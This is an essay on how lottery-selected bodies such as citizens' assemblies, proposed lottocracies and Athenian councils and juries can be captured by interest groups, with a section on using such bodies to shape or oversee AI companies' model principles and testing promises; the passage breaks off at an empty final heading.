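# How lottery-selected bodies get captured and what that means for AI deliberation

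## What lottery-selected bodies are and what it means to capture one

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by random draw. Ancient Athens staffed its courts and many of its offices this way. Several late medieval Italian republics did the same, with complications, and the trial jury is a related practice that survives today. The best-known modern form is the citizens' assembly, a group drawn by lot to match the population's make-up, which hears evidence on an issue, deliberates and makes recommendations. One of the most celebrated, in Ireland, recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed it by referendum in 2018.

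Estimates of how many such bodies have met depend on what is counted. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* lists 716 processes that public authorities ran between 1979 and 2023 in 28 of the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries, with more than 80,000 randomly selected members in total. The *2025 review* (2026) by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for citizen participation, uses a broader count and puts the number in Germany alone at over 400. Most are local. Cities and regions held 103 of the 148 processes that the OECD recorded from 2021 to 2023.

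Part of the appeal of choosing members by lottery is that the draw is hard to corrupt. The OECD argues that random selection can insulate a process from vested interests, and *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) repeats a point from the philosophy of sortition that an unpredictable result hinders bribery because the briber does not know in advance whom to pay. But this protects only the draw. Someone still has to compile the list of names, word the question, choose the witnesses and decide what happens to the answer, and a group that controls those steps may get what it wants even from randomly chosen members.

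Reformers now ask AI companies and governments to let lottery-selected bodies decide how AI models should behave, or how fast companies should develop them. The organisations whose conduct would be affected often pay for and run the process.

### From commission to response

An assembly begins with a commissioning body, which is the government, company or institute that orders it and will receive its recommendations. DemNext's *Before the Assembly*, a guide for organisers, allows at least two months for securing a commitment from the authorities and designing the process, and up to two more for the lottery. For much of that time the assembly has a question, a budget and a timetable but no members. The commissioning body can also cancel the assembly. In early 2026 the authorities in Geneva cancelled a long-planned one shortly before it was due to start, according to Swissinfo's *Are citizens’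 assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* (2026).

The lottery usually has two stages. Organisers first invite a large random sample of residents, then draw the final members from those who accept, known as the volunteer pool. Many people decline, and some kinds of people decline more than others. Flanigan and Volić (2026) note in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* that a plain draw from the volunteers would probably skew towards older and more educated people. Organisers therefore set quotas, which are required numbers of seats for groups defined by age, sex, education or another trait. In an example from de Azevedo and Gölz, an assembly of 100 must have exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 members with a college degree. In general, a panel of *k* people is valid if the number of members from each group *g* with a quota is between that group's lower limit *ℓ* and upper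 limit *u*.

Quotas can give some volunteers much better odds of selection than others. Suppose 300 people volunteer for those 100 seats and 200 of them have degrees. At most 23 graduates can be selected, so their average chance is no more than 23 in 200, or 11.5%. The 100 volunteers without degrees must fill at least 77 seats, so their average chance is at least 77%. To explain their own algorithm, de Azevedo and Gölz picture the final draw as pulling 100 names from the pool at random, discarding the result if it breaks any quota, and repeating until a panel meets every quota. Doing this literally would take far too long, so software uses shortcuts. Individuals are still chosen by chance, but their odds depend on who volunteered and on the quotas the organisers wrote.

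Once seated, the members read expert briefing material and question witnesses. Then they talk, mostly in small groups, with a facilitator running each discussion. The OECD defines deliberation as weighing evidence and a wide range of views in search of common ground, and distinguishes it from debate, where each side tries to win, and from bargaining, where people trade concessions. The goal is a proposal that a large proportion of members can at least accept. Members may vote as a step towards that proposal, or as a fallback if they can't agree.

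The recommendations then go to the commissioning body, which is usually free to ignore them. Elstub and Khoban, in *Citizens’ assemblies*, cite an unusually firm commitment from the mayor of Gdańsk, who promised to carry out any recommendation that more than 80% of members supported, but they note that even this influence depends on the mayor's discretion. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2023)6* (2023) makes a weaker request of member states' governments, that decision makers explain their choices to the participants and the public, including when they reject the results.

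### What counts as capture

The concept of capture comes from the study of regulation, where the usual worry is that an industry will control the agency meant to police it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as a process, or the outcome of one, in which rules meant to protect the public are repeatedly turned to serve the industry they govern, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They allow that a labour union or another organised interest could take the industry's place. In *Fighting Power with Power*, the political theorist Bagg (2021) widens the idea to any case in which public power serves a faction or private actor at the public's expense.

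Either way there are three parties: the public, the office holders who are supposed to serve it, and the group that steers those office holders. They are usually easy to tell apart in a regulatory agency but not in a citizens' assembly, where the office holders include the members and the civil servants, contractors and facilitators who do most of the supporting work. The commissioning body can also be the group that does the steering, as when ministers convene an assembly to lend respectability to a policy they have already settled on, or a company convenes one about its own product.

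The two definitions differ on whether capture requires intent. For Carpenter and Moss, there is no capture unless the interested group actively and knowingly pushes policy away from the public interest, however much the group benefits from the result. Bagg regards intent as common but not necessary. The stricter version is more useful for lottery-selected bodies, because almost every assembly has some unintended bias, and a definition that included such bias would no longer distinguish the cases where someone is working against the public. Carpenter and Moss openly accept the drawback that some real capture will go undiagnosed because nobody can document the intent. Their definition also requires that regulation be "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest, but most assemblies meet once and dissolve, so here a single decision has to be enough. Capture therefore means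 that a powerful group deliberately steers a public body towards the group's own interest and against the public's.

An invented case shows what counts as capture. A city council convenes an assembly on whether the local airport should build a third runway. An airport executive testifies in open session that the runway will bring jobs, a residents' group replies, and the members side with the executive. This is honest persuasion, and an assembly that no witness could persuade would be pointless. If the briefing booklet omits night-time noise because its writer ran short of time, the design is poor. If shift workers who live under the flight path rarely volunteer, the membership has an unintended bias. If the members recommend against the runway and the council approves it anyway and explains why, the council has rejected advice, as it was entitled to do. Capture starts when the airport company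 pressures the writer to omit the noise figures, or gets officials to change the question from whether to build a runway to where to build it.

An accidental flaw can also become a means of capture if someone works to preserve it. The airport company, for example, might notice that shift workers are missing and lobby against the attendance payments that would bring them in.

Judging whether a body has been captured requires some idea of the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, suggests judging regulators by the purposes written into the statutes they enforce. An assembly has no equivalent, since no law states what its members should have concluded. Bagg answers that people can agree on clear violations without agreeing on a general theory of the public interest, which is probably true of a bribed witness but less helpful with a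 slanted booklet. In practice, assemblies have to be judged largely on their procedures. One option is to use the Council of Europe's standards, which include independent recruitment, verifiable evidence from diverse sources and facilitators who do not drive conclusions. A breach of such standards shows that the process was bad, but it takes further evidence to show whether anyone made it bad on purpose, and to whose benefit.

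Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new system, and weak when special interests have reduced the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. The distinction also applies to assemblies. An assembly that a ministry has nudged on one point may still give better advice than the ministry would have produced alone, in which case it is sensible to repair the assembly.

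### Where control lies

A group that wants a particular result from an assembly has four places to work.

An interested group can influence who is eligible to be drawn. An eligibility filter is any rule or practice that decides whose name can enter the lottery or who can take a seat afterwards. Some filters are formal, such as a register of citizens or a minimum age. Others are practical, such as holding unpaid sessions on weekdays. Even when the draw itself is fair, the pool of names can favor a particular group.

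Capture can influence what the body is asked. Agenda setting includes choosing the question, framing it and ruling out options, and Elstub and Khoban observe that commissioning authorities usually do all of this before any member arrives. The resulting remit determines most of the later design, including which experts look relevant.

The third place is the assembly room, where control means deciding what members hear and how facilitators lead them. Organisers select the witnesses and the reading, often with the help of a balanced advisory board. Some of this control is legitimate. As Elstub and Khoban stress, an assembly is an artificial setting by design, and without facilitation the most confident speakers would probably dominate. But newcomers to a subject depend on the people who introduce them to it, and they depend on them more when the task is broad. This is why Bagg, in *Sortition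 as Anti-Corruption*, would rather give randomly chosen citizens narrow oversight questions than have them write laws.

In the last stage, the members have gone home and the commissioning body alone decides what to do with their recommendations. It can adopt the ones it likes and drop the others, a practice known as cherry-picking. It can also present something it had already planned to do as the assembly's achievement. Neither requires tampering with the assembly. An interest group that failed to sway the members can also still lobby the officials who read their report.

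Randomness acts directly only on the first of these, and only on part of it.

### Why capture is hard to prove

Looking at who gained from a policy is an unreliable way to detect capture. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who points out that any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. If a winner is about as likely to turn up without capture as with it, finding one barely changes the odds that capture took place. Yet George Stigler, the economist whose work in the 1970s shaped the modern theory of regulation, recommended deducing a policy's true purpose from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss think this method has misled a generation of researchers.

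One of their examples concerns American rules on cotton dust in textile mills. Large firms stopped pressing for changes once they had complied, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the rules as a barrier to new competitors. They may have, but the rules could also have lasted because of inertia, the many veto points in American government, or public support. Documents can mislead in the same way. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, predicting that it would come to share the railroads' point of view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, though it shows only what Olney expected.

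Carpenter and Moss say that anyone claiming capture must meet three requirements. They must give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the special interest, and show that the group intentionally pursued the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Few cases meet all three. Carpenter and Moss think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business, is probably the closest to a full demonstration in the United States, but even there they call the proof of the third requirement elusive.

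Capture is even harder to identify in assemblies. If an assembly recommends what the commissioning government already wanted, the government may have steered it. But the government may also have picked a topic on which it knew informed people tended to agree with it, or the evidence may simply have supported the recommendation. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence beyond the recommendation itself, such as successive drafts of the question, correspondence about which witnesses to drop, or a comparison group that received the same question with a different briefing.

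Much of the available evidence therefore concerns whether capture *could* happen. An experiment can show that a slanted briefing changes people's opinions, but not whether anyone has used one to influence a real assembly. Interviews can show who had the opportunity, as they do for the permanent assembly in East Belgium, and a contract can show who had a veto. Evidence that capture *did* happen has to connect a particular group to a particular act, and that act to a changed result.

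The lack of known cases of capture is only weak evidence that assemblies resist it. Most assemblies have only given advice, so interest groups have had little reason to spend money on steering them, and any that did would have kept quiet about it. That is a reason to examine the points of control before an assembly gets real power. But missing evidence should not itself count as a sign of capture, because a theory that treated it that way could never be proved wrong.

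## Arguments over whether a lottery makes capture easier or harder

Most assemblies only give advice, so theorists who ask how a lottery would hold up under serious pressure have had to imagine bodies with more power. Their usual test case is lottocracy, in which citizens drawn by lot make the laws in place of elected legislators. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes one version in *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, an interview with Rutgers, his university. It would have 30 legislatures, each covering a single subject, such as transport or education, with 300 randomly chosen members serving three-year terms. The political theorist Hélène Landemore would also replace elected legislators. Arash Abizadeh, another theorist, would keep an elected chamber and fill only the second chamber by lot. According to Bagg, the second chamber would mainly act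 as a check on the first.

### No campaigns and no careers

The case for lotteries begins with a criticism of elections. In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, Guerrero (2021) argues that voters can hold a politician to account only if they know what the politician has done, understand the issue and can tell whether the result is good for them or for the country. Most voters can't do this, because one vote almost never decides an election and they therefore have little reason to study policy. Politicians who aren't closely watched are then free to serve the wealthy interests that help keep them in office. Guerrero counts this as capture even when the politicians have come to believe in what they are doing because they heard only from convenient experts. On the stricter definition, politicians who sincerely hold such beliefs are captured only if someone worked to mislead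 them.

A lottery takes away several of the usual means of influence. Members need no campaign money, so they owe nothing to donors, and they have no political career for a party or patron to threaten. Their short terms leave less time to cultivate them. They are also numerous and equal, with no party leader to deliver a block of votes, so an interest group would need to win over 151 separate people in one of Guerrero's legislatures. Bagg adds that ordinary citizens don't share the blind spots of the political class, and that the cruder methods that remain, such as cash bribes and threats, are easier to police than a hint about a future job.

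Abizadeh and others also point out that members drawn by lot would resemble the population, so they should have few shared interests that conflict with everyone else's. Citizens in assemblies and similar forums have deliberated well, and Landemore infers that a randomly selected parliament would do the same.

### What members lose with re-election

Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, accept that a lottery would end dependence on campaign donations, but doubt that it would end dependence on the donors, who could reward members after they leave office. A trade association known for giving good jobs to former legislators who helped it doesn't have to make an explicit offer. An elected politician who responds too eagerly risks losing the next election, whereas a member chosen by lot is leaving anyway and has only one chance to profit.

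So a person with no political career may still be thinking about their career outside politics. Rules could bar members from taking such jobs, but Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a review of Guerrero's book, says it isn't clear why safeguards like this wouldn't work equally well on elected politicians.

A large membership also protects a chamber less than it seems to. A trade association known for rewarding its friends is in effect making an offer to all 300 members at once, and if 130 already agree with it, it needs only 21 more for a majority. Landa and Pevnick note that even members who would prefer to live under a clean system may be tempted to sell out, because no one member's honesty is essential to keeping the chamber honest.

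Landa and Pevnick consider three possible substitutes for re-election. The first is a sense of civic duty, which would restrain some members, but the system would rely on people turning down large rewards. The second is punishing misconduct, as many historical lottery systems did. This would frighten off cautious people and leave a chamber of the bold and the politically ambitious. Quotas for age and sex would not correct this, and they think compulsory service would restrict individual freedom too much. The third is the chamber's resemblance to the public, which should lead it to reject laws that most of the public would hate. But members acquire interests in office that other citizens lack, notably in their own pay and pensions, and they can still do favours for narrow groups.

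How much this matters depends on how strongly the threat of losing an election restrains politicians. Landa and Pevnick think it restrains them a good deal, because voters can judge results without understanding the policies that produced them. That is plausible for a cut in pensions, but much less so for the rules of a broadband auction, where few voters would notice a bad result or know whom to blame. A lottery would therefore give up little accountability on obscure subjects, which is where Guerrero's complaint about elections is strongest. Landa and Pevnick are also defending well-designed elections, and they admit that existing elections are not well designed.

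Elections also attract public attention. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects, in Elstub and Khoban's summary, that the public neither authorises randomly chosen members nor can hold them to account, and that deliberation may lead them to views the public does not share. Letting them decide, on her view, asks everyone else to defer blindly. Her objection concerns legitimacy, but it also points to a difficulty in detecting capture. Members may disagree with the public because they have learned something important or because someone has misled them, and an outsider can't tell which from the disagreement alone. Guerrero expects single-subject legislatures to help by keeping neglected issues in view and making attempts at capture more visible. They might help people who follow the subject notice capture, but those people would still have no vote with which to respond.

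### Newcomers and the people who brief them

The philosopher Umbers (2017) argues in *The Institutions of Democracy* that campaign money is not the main channel of influence. He cites figures showing that the United States sees about five times as much spending on lobbying as on campaigns, and that corporations and trade associations account for around 84% of interest groups' lobbying spending. Spending is a poor measure of influence, but the figures suggest that a large lobbying industry would remain if campaigns were abolished. Companies could also still threaten to move jobs abroad, which any government has to take seriously, however its members were chosen.

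Umbers then argues that members chosen by lot would be easy to lobby. He cites studies of term limits, which force out experienced legislators, and reports that interest groups gain power relative to legislators once the limits take effect. New legislators know less, so they rely more on what lobbyists tell them. Members chosen by lot could not stay on either, so Umbers sees a clear risk that the same would happen to them.

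The inference is only partly sound. Inexperience is certainly a problem for members chosen by lottery too, and a bigger one, because new legislators have usually at least worked in politics. But legislators with term limits may want to run for another office, and some of the lobbyists' advantage could come from the money and support that such a campaign needs. A lottery would remove that part. New legislators also deal with every subject at once and hear from whoever gets an appointment, whereas Guerrero's members would spend three years on one subject and hear from opposing witnesses. The studies give good reason to think that newcomers will depend on someone, but they don't show that it has to be a lobbyist.

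Civil servants could capture a lottery-selected chamber. Landa and Pevnick expect a chamber with high turnover to rely heavily on permanent officials, who know the existing laws and can stall a policy they dislike until its supporters leave. Longer terms would let members learn enough to resist officials, but would also give interest groups more time to build relationships with members. Landa and Pevnick do not show that every term length is bad. A four-year term might keep both kinds of capture tolerable, and they concede that some design may do so.

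Both they and Umbers reject Landemore's inference from existing assemblies. Members who only advise attract few lobbyists, and they can easily be generous because they may never have to give anything up as a result of their recommendations. Both conditions change if the same people have power to make law. This is a good reason to distrust the favourable evidence, but it is not evidence that a lawmaking assembly would do badly.

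### Bagg's case for narrower tasks

Bagg takes the critics' worries about dependence seriously and asks what task would preserve a lottery's advantages. His answer rests on a claim about legislation, which he explicitly says is not about the abilities of ordinary people.

Legislation has no fixed subject matter, and people fight over what should be on the agenda as well as what to do about it. Decisions also compete for the same money and affect one another, so a legislator can't judge a hospital bill properly without some view about schools and taxes. Bagg thinks even gifted people would need years of training to form independent opinions across that range.

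Long training would undo much of what the lottery achieved. Fewer kinds of people could commit to it, and those who did would pick up the habits and connections of politicians. Above all, the people who designed and delivered the training would decide what counts as relevant, which experts sound respectable and which options seem realistic, so they would become an obvious target for any interest group.

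The natural remedy is to shorten the terms, but members with less time to learn the same complicated job rely even more on how staff frame it. Another remedy is to narrow the topic, as Guerrero does. Somebody then has to decide where transport ends and environment begins, and how much money each gets. Bagg regards these as perhaps the most consequential decisions, and the organisers would be making them out of public view. Guerrero acknowledges problems with budgets, coherence and the division of subjects, and believes that good design can solve them. It may, but whoever administers that design will have considerable power.

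Abizadeh proposes pairing the lottery chamber with an elected one, which would leave political parties to guide the lottery chamber's members. Bagg considers this an improvement because parties at least contest the agenda in public. But the members would still have to judge the overall wisdom of laws on many subjects, and they would most likely side with the existing parties.

Restricting such a chamber to a veto can leave it with little influence over policy. Landa and Pevnick discuss a proposal by the political theorist Alex Zakaras for a randomly selected chamber that could approve or reject bills but not amend them. In a simple example, policies lie on a line from 0 to 10. The current law is at 0, the chamber wants 5 and the elected legislature wants 10. Since the chamber will accept anything closer to 5 than the current law is, the legislature can propose 9.9 and get it through. The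 veto does more when the current law is already close to what the public wants. If the law starts at 4, the legislature can't get past 6. Landa and Pevnick conclude that, in general, a chamber too weak to be worth capturing is also too weak to do much good.

Bagg's solution is to have randomly chosen citizens judge particular decisions made under existing laws instead of judging the laws themselves.

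### How an oversight jury would work

An oversight jury is a small body drawn by lot to judge one narrow question against a stated standard. Bagg models it on the trial jury. For example, an outside group might allege that a regulator favoured the companies at the public's expense when it approved a merger. Randomly chosen citizens would be required to serve for a few days or at most a few weeks, hear an advocate for each side and decide whether the group had proved its case. Some reviews could begin with such an appeal and others automatically, for instance whenever a defence contract exceeds a certain value. The jury might be able to overturn the decision or only to send it for further review.

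The design answers several of the earlier objections. Members need little training, and most of what they learn comes from openly partisan advocates who have a strong incentive to expose each other's omissions. Compulsory service keeps the jury from filling with enthusiasts, and two weeks is a much smaller burden than three years. Anonymity and monitoring after the trial, which courts already use, would make bribery difficult.

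But someone still has to write the question put to the jurors and the standard of proof they apply. Bagg suggests that lawmakers might require challengers to a defence contract to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the beneficiaries actively manipulated officials. Carpenter and Moss found intent hard to prove even in their best historical case, so a jury bound by that standard would probably clear almost everyone. A legislature friendly to contractors could choose the standard for that reason. Bagg replies that any oversight body can suffer from biased designers. That is true, but it means that drawing the jurors by lot doesn't protect against them. The two sides' advocates may also be unevenly matched, unless the public pays for the weaker side.

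The objection Bagg takes most seriously is that juries would add another way to block reform. A company might accuse its regulator of favouring a competitor every time a new rule cost it money. Bagg recommends caution and experiment, but he still thinks juries are worth trying on balance.

A jury with a narrow task also can't make proposals. It can strike down a corrupt contract but can't point out that the government has ignored housing for ten years. Bagg suggests that some juries could evaluate agenda items put forward by outside groups, which would recover a little of this power. But the more freely they did so, the more their work would resemble the open-ended task he wants to avoid.

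### Writing an AI model's principles, or judging a company's promise

Suppose an AI company convenes an assembly to write an AI constitution, the set of written principles used to train its next model's behaviour. Members must decide what the constitution should cover, how the model should weigh a user's wishes against harm to other people, and when it should obey the company. They also need to know how reliably training turns a written sentence into behaviour, and the people who know most about that work for the company. If an engineer says that an option the company dislikes is impractical, members will have trouble checking whether that is true.

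Shortening the assembly to a weekend doesn't help, because the company will then supply a draft for the members to amend. Confining it to medical advice means the company has chosen that topic over, say, sales to the military, and its staff will decide what happens when the medical principles conflict with the rest. The staff may use this discretion honestly, but the members would find it hard to know whether they had.

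Now suppose the company has publicly promised to give outside testers 30 days with every new model before release. An oversight jury must decide only whether the company kept that promise for the model it released in May. One advocate speaks for the company and another for a consumer group, and both produce dates, contracts and emails. The jurors can decide this competently within days, and nobody has to teach them what a good AI model is.

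The company still has influence because it wrote the promise. It can argue that the May release was an update and not a new model. Next year it can promise "appropriate" testing, and no jury could easily find that it had broken that promise. Unless the jury can compel the company to hand over records, it may never see the relevant email. Even if every juror thinks that testers need 90 days, the jury can't say so in its verdict, and a favourable verdict on a weak promise would give the company excellent publicity. The jury is most useful when somebody other than the company has set the commitment, but that is an open-ended task of the kind that Bagg would not give to a lottery-selected body.

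Theory can establish where discretion lies and who gains it when a design changes, but not how often people abuse it. Landa and Pevnick call their comparison primarily theoretical because no lottocracy exists to study, and Umbers describes his discussion as somewhat speculative. Much of their disagreement with Guerrero depends on quantities that nobody can work out by reasoning alone, such as how many members would trade a vote for a job, or how often voters punish a politician for an obscure favour. The closest thing to a trial is the history of cities that governed partly by lot. Landa and Pevnick think that history can help identify problems to look for, but can't settle which system is better.

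## Athens: what the written sources say about volunteers, scrutiny and bribed juries

For most of the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athens used lotteries to fill the Council of 500, which prepared business for the Assembly, a mass meeting of male citizens that made the final decisions on policy. It also used them to fill most magistracies, usually boards of ten men who ran things like the markets and public contracts, and to assign citizens to juries of several hundred. *The Athenian Constitution* (2008 edition), written by Aristotle or a student in the 330s or 320s BC, is the fullest account of these procedures. Its author knew them well but had little sympathy for popular leaders. Most of the other evidence comes from speeches by people trying to win court cases.

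### Who could be drawn

Only male citizens over thirty could serve, and a citizen needed two citizen parents. The first check came at eighteen, when the members of a youth's deme (his local district) voted on his age and birth. If they decided he wasn't free-born, he could appeal to a court, but if he lost, the city sold him as a slave.

Service in Athens depended mainly on volunteering. Aristotle reports a complaint that the common people always put themselves forward as jurors, while men of better position stayed away. Modern assemblies also depend on volunteers, but theirs usually skew toward the better-off. Pay was part of the reason common Athenians volunteered. Jurors received three obols a day and councillors five. According to Aristotle, Pericles, the leading politician of the mid-fifth century, introduced jury pay to compete with Cimon, a rich rival who fed his neighbours from his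 own estate. The historian Paul Millett argues that pay freed ordinary citizens from depending on men like Cimon. Taylor (2007), in *From the Whole Citizen Body?*, finds little support for the opposing view that such patronage survived in the countryside.

The law also divided citizens into four property classes and barred the lowest, the thetes, from every office, leaving them only the Assembly and the juries. By the fourth century this ban was largely ignored. Aristotle remarks that no candidate asked his class would say he was one of the thetes. The treasurers of Athena, who looked after the goddess's statue and the money stored with it, legally had to come from the richest class, but in practice whoever won the draw took the post, even if he was quite poor.

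The clearest report of a corrupted lottery is about who controlled the posts before the draw. Athens used to divide some magistracies among the demes, and the demes sold them. The city responded by drawing those magistrates from the much larger tribes, but it still let the demes fill the Council. Aristotle reports this in one sentence and does not say who bought the posts or whether anyone bought a Council seat.

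Historians disagree about how well the Council represented the citizens. It had fifty members from each of ten tribes, and nobody could serve more than two one-year terms in his life. Over thirty years the city therefore needed at least 7,500 different councillors, from a body of perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 adult male citizens. The historian Mogens Herman Hansen has used such figures to argue that a large share of citizens must have served. Critics reply that many of the councillors whom historians can identify were wealthy, though that may be partly because rich families left more records. Taylor finds that the lottery spread offices widely across Athenian territory, whereas elections favoured demes near the city.

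### Scrutiny after the draw

A man chosen by lot had to pass a scrutiny called the dokimasia before he could take up his post. Florence later vetted its candidates before drawing names instead. Todd explains in *The Athenian Procedure(s) of Dokimasia* that the outgoing Council examined the incoming one, a court examined most magistrates, and both examined the nine archons, the senior magistrates. Jurors faced no scrutiny, though a man who sat on a jury while disqualified risked prosecution.

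According to Aristotle, a future archon had to say who his father, mother and both grandfathers were, and which demes the men belonged to. He was then asked whether he had a shrine to Apollo, a shrine to Zeus and a family tomb, and where they were. He was also asked whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had gone on the required military campaigns. Witnesses confirmed his answers, and the examiner asked whether anyone wished to accuse him. If someone did, he and his accuser both spoke before the vote. If no one did, a single person at one time cast the vote, but later all the examiners had to vote, so that a candidate who had got rid of his accusers might still fail.

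None of these questions tested a man's competence or politics, but accusers raised his politics anyway, especially after 403 BC. In 404, the year Athens lost a long war with Sparta, oligarchs known as the Thirty seized power with Spartan help and killed at least 1,500 people. The democracy restored in 403 declared an amnesty for nearly everyone outside the Thirty. But a man's conduct under their rule could still come up at his scrutiny, as it does in three speeches by Lysias, a professional speechwriter.

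Lysias's *Before the Council* (1930 translation) is the defence of a young man named Mantitheus, who denies serving in the cavalry under the Thirty or taking any part in their government. His opponents relied on a cavalry register, which he says omits many men who admit they served and includes some who were abroad. According to *A Brief Summary and Analysis of Lysias' For Mantitheus*, he also argues that cavalry service alone shouldn't disqualify someone who had harmed nobody.

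Lysias wrote the opposite argument for a different client. In *On the Scrutiny of Evandros* (1930 translation), the accuser tells the councillors that they would reject an incoming colleague who was listed as a cavalryman under the Thirty, even if nobody accused him. Evidently there was no settled rule, or a good speechwriter could argue around it.

The Evandros case also shows how a politician could use scrutiny to change the result of a draw. In 382 BC, two decades after the Thirty fell, Evandros came up for scrutiny as a candidate for archon only because the examiners had rejected another man, Leodamas. The accuser says that a politician named Thrasybulus had spoken against Leodamas and was now defending Evandros. He adds that too little time remained before the new year for a court to sit, and suggests that Evandros had arranged the delay. If this is true, Thrasybulus had removed one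 man chosen by lot and was helping another into his place. But the accuser was a friend of Leodamas, and only his side of the case survives.

Philon, the target of Lysias's *Against Philon, On his Scrutiny* (1930 translation), had moved across the border during the civil war and had not supported the Thirty. His accuser, a councillor whose oath required him to expose any unsuitable man drawn by lot, alleges that Philon returned to rob elderly citizens. He argues that a councillor must be a citizen and also have his heart set on being one. This test is much vaguer than a cavalry list, and an accuser could use it against almost anyone who had been cautious in a crisis.

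Scrutiny probably didn't work well as a filter on loyalty. The speeches don't record the verdicts, and Todd mentions only a few known rejections, although 500 councillors and several hundred magistrates took office each year. Most scrutinies left no trace, so the rate of rejection is unknown. In one known case, according to Lysias, the examiners rejected the politician Theramenes as a general in about 405 BC, yet within two years he was one of the Thirty. Scrutiny could keep a man with a known record out of a particular post, but it couldn't take away his influence, and it was probably much worse at spotting someone who had not yet betrayed the democracy.

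### Who set the agenda

The Assembly could vote only on questions that the Council had considered first, and anyone who carried a motion without this step could be prosecuted. A modern citizens' assembly usually receives its question from a government, but in Athens the Council, which was itself drawn by lot, prepared the questions for the Assembly. That made the Council an obvious target for anyone who wanted to keep a subject off the agenda.

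The Athenians protected the Assembly's agenda mainly by rotation. The fifty councillors from each tribe took a turn of 35 or 36 days as the prytanes, the committee that wrote the agenda, in an order decided by lottery. Their chairman, also chosen by lot, served for one night and one day and could never serve again. For each meeting he drew lots to pick one councillor from each of the other nine tribes to preside, so the men who had written the agenda didn't run the debate. During each committee's term, the law also required the Assembly to consider the grain supply, the country's defence and whether magistrates were doing their jobs, and to hold another meeting where any petitioner could speak on any matter.

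Citizens could also amend a proposal from the floor. In 411 BC, when the Assembly was considering a motion to set up a drafting committee, a man named Cleitophon moved that the committee should study some older laws as well. A single citizen could also stop a proposal by suing its author for making an illegal one. This was a way to stop a captured Council, but it could also help one man obstruct an honest one. *How the "Crown Case" Came to Trial and Why* (Carawan 2019) describes how the Council approved an honour for the politician Demosthenes in 336 BC and his rival Aeschines sued before the Assembly could enact it. The Council's year ended before the case came to court, so the proposal lapsed, and the trial took place only in 330.

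Aristotle says the Council used to choose the plans for public buildings and award the contract for Athena's ceremonial robe, until the Athenians decided it was showing favouritism and gave the work to a jury drawn by lot. He also approved of a broader shift of power from the Council to the people, because he thought small bodies were easier to corrupt than large ones. But a typical jury was no larger than the Council. Timing was probably a more important difference, because councillors sat for a whole year and anyone could find out who they were, while a juror learned which court he would sit in on the day of the trial.

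### How to make a jury hard to bribe

According to Aristotle, jury bribery began some time after jury pay, and the first man to try it was Anytus, a general who had lost the fortress of Pylos. Anytus was tried for the loss and "escaped by bribing the jury". Aristotle wrote this some eighty years later, among other complaints about paid juries, and does not say how Anytus did it. An acquittal is weak evidence of a bribe. But Aristotle elsewhere lists Anytus among the political moderates, a group he treats kindly, so he probably wasn't repeating the story out of spite.

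A briber has to reach the right jurors before the trial and then check that they voted as agreed. The procedure Aristotle describes made both difficult.

Each volunteer arrived at his tribe's entrance with a boxwood ticket that carried his name, his father's name, his deme and one of ten letters, and dropped it into a chest marked with his letter. An archon drew one ticket from each chest, and its owner hung all the tickets from that chest on a bar. Aristotle explains that the ticket-hanger was chosen by lot because a permanent one might have tampered with the results.

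The tickets then hung in the allotment machine, or kleroterion, in five columns, one for each letter, so each row held five men's tickets. The archon then used black and white cubes, one for each row. All five men in a row were selected if their cube was white and went home if it was black. If there were 100 tickets and the court needed 40 jurors, there would be 20 rows, eight white cubes and twelve black ones. A dishonest ticket-hanger could put a friend in the third row, but he couldn't know whether the third cube would be white.

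Some details of the machine are uncertain. Papazarkadas, in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures*, proposes dating the surviving marble machines to the 160s BC, well over a century after Aristotle's account. *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria* calls the first step obscure and says some of the repeated draws seem redundant.

Each man selected then drew a counter that assigned him to a court. The archon put the man's ticket in that court's box, and an attendant gave him a staff in the court's colour, so that he would be noticed if he tried to enter a different one. Aristotle says the purpose was to prevent anyone from gathering jurors of his choice in one court. The draw also made bribery in advance much more expensive. A defendant who wanted to buy 100 votes on a jury of 500 would have to pay 100 men if he knew who the jurors would be. If the jury were drawn at random from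 6,000 volunteers, each would have a one-in-twelve chance of sitting on it, so the defendant would have to pay 1,200 men to expect 100 votes, and hope that none of them reported him.

Once the courts were full, another lottery assigned a magistrate to each, so a litigant couldn't arrange for a friendly one to preside. Lots also chose the juror who timed the speeches with a water-clock and the four who counted the votes, which protected against cheating in either job.

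Jurors voted in secret. Each received two bronze ballots, one with a hollow stem for the prosecutor and one with a solid stem for the defendant. Officials handed them out in full view of both litigants so that nobody could receive two of the same kind. The juror covered the ends of the stems with his fingers, put the ballot he wanted to count into a bronze urn and discarded the other in a wooden one. The lid of the bronze urn admitted only one ballot at a time. A briber could therefore see the total but not whether any juror he had paid had voted as agreed.

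A rich defendant could still let it be known that he would be generous to the whole jury if it acquitted him, without needing to know how anyone voted. The lottery also had no effect on who turned up that morning. Aristotle gives the reasons for the rules but no figures on bribery before or after them, so his account is better evidence of what worried the Athenians than of how well the rules worked.

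### What the lottery did not prevent

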